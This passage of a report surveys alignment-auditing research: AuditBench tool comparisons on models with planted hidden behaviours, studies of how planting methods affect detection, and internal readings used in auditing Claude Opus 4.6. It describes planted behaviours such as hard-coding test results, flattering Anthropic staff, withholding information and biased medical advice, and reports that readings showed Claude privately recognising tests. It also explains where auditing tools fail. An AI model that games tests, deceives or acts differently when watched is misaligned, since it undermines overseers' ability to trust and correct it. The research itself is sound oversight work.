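| Example conversations | Weaker | Up from 33.5% to 34.4% |
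| Invented documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

The chat figure for each group comes from 224 audits, so its standard error is about three points even if the audits are independent. The gain of 6.7 points is modest evidence of a real benefit, and the gain of 0.9 could easily be due to chance.

Averaged over all four groups, the white-box tools made almost no difference, but that average includes steering the target towards honesty, which cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. The other four tools averaged about 39%, a little over three percentage points better than chat.

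Text completion, the best black-box tool, also gets most of its score from the models trained on documents. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits in those two groups but 58.0% overall, which means it succeeded in only about 31% of audits of models trained on conversations. This is probably because a model trained on thousands of documents about PRISM-4 can easily write another one, which the agent can then read. Developers don't normally cause unwanted behaviour by training a model on descriptions of it, so this advantage may not carry over to real audits. On the hardest group, the models with conversation data and stronger training, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

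Internal readings also helped a lot in some cases that the averages don't show. Some of the models are sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user brings up specific legislation. On one such model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits by chat, 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 of 16 with activation oracles. The autoencoder's features for AI governance and criticism of government prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. Text completion and prefilling with a helper did slightly better than the oracles, at 15 of 16 each. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find the models that flatter Anthropic's researchers. User sampling did, because the models wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the models treated staff of different companies.

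### From useful output to a correct answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an agent, by giving its output to a model that guessed the behaviour in one step. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three reasons for it.

Agents often don't use a tool, or use it badly. In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When the agent could prefill the target's response, it often started the response with words the target would probably have written anyway. The helper model solved much of this problem by doing the work for the agent.

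A tool can also distract the agent from better ideas. One black-box tool gave the agent summaries from Petri, a program that automatically tests models in many simulated scenarios. With these summaries, the agent questioned the target only about a third as often. It got better at finding models that defer to users who are wrong (41 of 64 audits, up from 17) but worse at finding those that withhold information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60). Steering the target towards honesty also misled the agent, because steered models often reported faults they didn't have.

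Even when the agent reads the right evidence, it may not form the right hypothesis. For a model that hard-codes test results, the sparse autoencoder had a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a good clue for someone who already suspects the behaviour. The agent instead asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. It also misread black-box evidence. Petri's summaries plainly described a model that grows increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent took this for flattery.

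Claude Haiku 4.5 is far behind the leading models of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes an earlier agent that uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but it was tested on different models, so its score can't be compared with 35.5%. A stronger agent might make better use of internal readings. It might also ask better questions, which would raise the success rate of chat and leave the tools with less to add. Researchers would have to repeat the audits with a stronger agent to learn which effect is larger.

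### How the planting affects the result

AuditBench planted behaviours in two ways and got quite different results from them. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) studied how results depend on the planting method, using seven training techniques and 61 small models with about a billion weights each. The study planted three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

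Six of the techniques add the quirk to a finished model using preference pairs, example conversations or documents, each with or without unrelated text mixed in. For the seventh, the researchers added the quirk to the public data from Olmo 2's original preference training, so the model learned it along with everything else. This is closer to how an accidental habit like ChatGPT's goblins develops.

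A model that shows its quirk more often is easier to catch, whatever tool the auditor uses. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, in most cases to within six percentage points. Internal methods still revealed the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. The ranking of the training techniques varied with the quirk and the model family, though quirks trained in with edited original data were usually among the hardest to find. Mixing in unrelated text, which other researchers had recommended to make model organisms more realistic, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

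The researchers also trained fresh "student" models on the answers of models that already had a quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk with an average accuracy of 41.1% in the original models but only 16.3% in the students. For students of models trained on preference pairs, accuracy was 5.6%. One possible explanation is that artificial training data have an unusual style that leaves traces the tools detect. Students learn from ordinary-looking answers, so they wouldn't acquire those traces.

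This suggests that auditing games can make tools that use a model's internals look better than they would be on a behaviour that arose naturally. The evidence is limited because the models were tiny and the quirks harmless. To check that the differences weren't just luck, Szablewski and colleagues retrained one family of models with the data in a different order and got much the same results.

Planting a behaviour can also damage the model, which affects black-box methods too. *Pando* (2026) is a benchmark of models that each follow a hidden decision rule, such as when to buy a car. An agent receives ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability method, and must predict more. When the models explained their decisions faithfully, asking them worked at least as well as every white-box method. Internal tools are therefore most useful when a model's explanations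 are missing or misleading.

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 of the Pando models that had not been trained to explain themselves. The models' conversation quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's, and their written reasoning had become easy to distinguish from the original's. Because training had taught them to answer only "yes" or "no", at least one gave no reasons when asked. Asking such a model for an explanation is useless, so a comparison based on it underestimates what black-box methods could do with a normal model.

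AuditBench had a similar fault at first. In 20.3% of the transcripts Sheshadri and colleagues sampled, the target model had written the user's reply as well as its own. They traced this to an error in the training data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

Damage to a model can also hide a behaviour from internal tools. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 models from the Lottery study and found that the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Szablewski and colleagues found that more realistic training often makes a quirk harder to read. These findings seem to conflict, but both can be true because artificial training may leave readable traces in one model and scramble the activations of another.

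In a more lifelike test, Wang and colleagues planted three biases in models that answer medical questions. The models were too ready to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, to choose aggressive treatment for young patients, or to give Asian patients low doses. An AI investigator audited 163 of these models, and a judge scored its reports from 1 to 5. All three white-box tools helped with the racial bias, but steering lowered the score for the age bias by 0.21. Without these tools, the investigator did better on models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79).

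The relationship between damage and detection was also inconsistent. An internal tool found more of the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less of the gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability. Wang and colleagues stress that these are correlations, which don't show whether less damage would make an audit easier or harder.

### Internal readings in audits of released models

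Developers also audit models before release using tools that read the models' internals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes an alignment assessment, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how internal readings contributed to it.

A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. A verbaliser turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training reduces the error:

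loss = |original activation − activation rebuilt from the text|²

The autoencoders are trained to reconstruct activations from text, and the reconstruction is less accurate if the text leaves out something important. Researchers therefore don't need to know in advance what an activation stands for. Training an activation oracle does require this knowledge. The trained autoencoders account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. But the loss measures only reconstruction, so a text can score well and still contain false statements.

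In one case, the readings helped researchers find the cause of a fault. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In a Russian example, the readings repeatedly described the user as really a native Russian speaker, well before the model wrote any Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. The readings prompted them to check the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

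Lee and colleagues argue that an internal finding should count as evaluation only if it is falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The language case nearly meets this standard. From the readings, the researchers identified a possible cause that they could look for in the data, and they found the same pattern in five transcripts with five different languages. However, searching the data for answers in the wrong language might have found the same error, so the readings were useful but may not have been necessary.

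In another case, internal readings affected how much auditors could trust a good test result. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test for destructive actions while coding. In 16% of cases, the readings showed signs that Claude recognised it was being tested, although Claude never wrote this. The figure was 26% for a popular coding benchmark and under 1% for real conversations.

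This finding is harder to check than the one about languages, because nobody has a record of what the model represented. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the signs became rarer when they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, as expected if the readings were accurate. However, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the verbaliser, like an activation oracle, can add inferences of its own. It might recognise a test from details of the prompt even if the audited model had not.

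Anthropic knows that the texts can be wrong. One text generated for a two-line poem about a rabbit quoted a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. The company's researchers look for themes that recur across many texts, treat these as hypotheses and try to confirm them by other means. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that this approach works best for claims about the prompt, where people need it least because they can read the prompt themselves. Claims about the model's internal processing are harder to check because there is no transcript of that processing to compare them with.

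Interventions can provide some of the missing evidence. In the poem, the readings suggested that Opus 4.6 had planned to end on "rabbit" before it began the second line. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the text, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. When the steering was strong enough, the model changed its rhyme about half the time. The reading had therefore identified something that influences the output, though not the whole plan.

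Anthropic also tested the method in an auditing game, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, come from one hidden motivation. Investigators with the autoencoder found the motivation in 12% to 15% of audits, while those with other interpretability tools found it in under 3%. No investigator had access to the data that taught the model this motivation.

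The rise from 3% to 12% is a clear improvement from a low base. If each audit succeeds independently, ten audits have a 72% chance of at least one success at the 12% rate, compared with 26% at the 3% rate. Someone would still have to recognise the right answer among ten reports that mostly disagree.

### What outside evaluators can see

Anthropic's auditors had the model's weights, its earlier versions and its training data. Outside evaluators usually have less, and what they can find depends on what the developer lets them use:

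| Access | What it allows | Evidence of its value |
|---|---|---|
| Chat and system prompts | Asking questions and setting up scenarios | 35.5% success in AuditBench |
| Control over the raw text that the model continues | Prefilling, user sampling and text completion | 51.6% to 58.0% in AuditBench with a helper model |
| Activations | Probes, oracles, autoencoders and steering | From 3.8 points below chat to 6.7 above it in AuditBench |
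| An earlier version of the model | Comparing activations before and after training | Generally needed for the best results in the Lottery study |
| Training data and records | Tracing a behaviour to its cause | Confirmed why Opus 4.6 switched languages |

Sheshadri and colleagues liken ordinary chat access to what most companies offer through their programming interfaces. Developers could also give evaluators control over the raw text without handing over weights. In AuditBench, this control helped auditors more than access to activations did, although mainly with models trained on documents.

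An evaluator can also work with activations without a copy of the weights if the developer runs the tools and returns the results. The evaluator then has to trust that the developer ran them correctly and on the version it will release. Evaluators may also have only a few days, as Apollo Research did with GPT-6 Astra, which limits how much they can analyze. A natural language autoencoder, for example, writes hundreds of tokens about each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take three million tokens at 300 tokens each.

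An earlier version of a model helps an auditor only if it lacks the behaviour being investigated. Researchers who plant a quirk know to use the version from before they planted it. Szablewski and colleagues found that their tools often did poorly without such a reference, and they warn that many frontier models have no natural one. If a behaviour developed over months of training, an auditor might need many checkpoints to find when it began.

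Training records can let auditors explain what they would otherwise only suspect. An outside evaluator with access only to activations might have worked out that Opus 4.6 represented the user as a Russian speaker, but would have needed the training data, or someone at Anthropic willing to search it, to find the mismatched translations.

In September 2026, when Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators within the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedding evaluators does not by itself give them access to activations, earlier checkpoints or training data. An embedded evaluator who could only chat with the model would have the same tools as the AuditBench agent that missed the planted behaviour in nearly two thirds of its audits.
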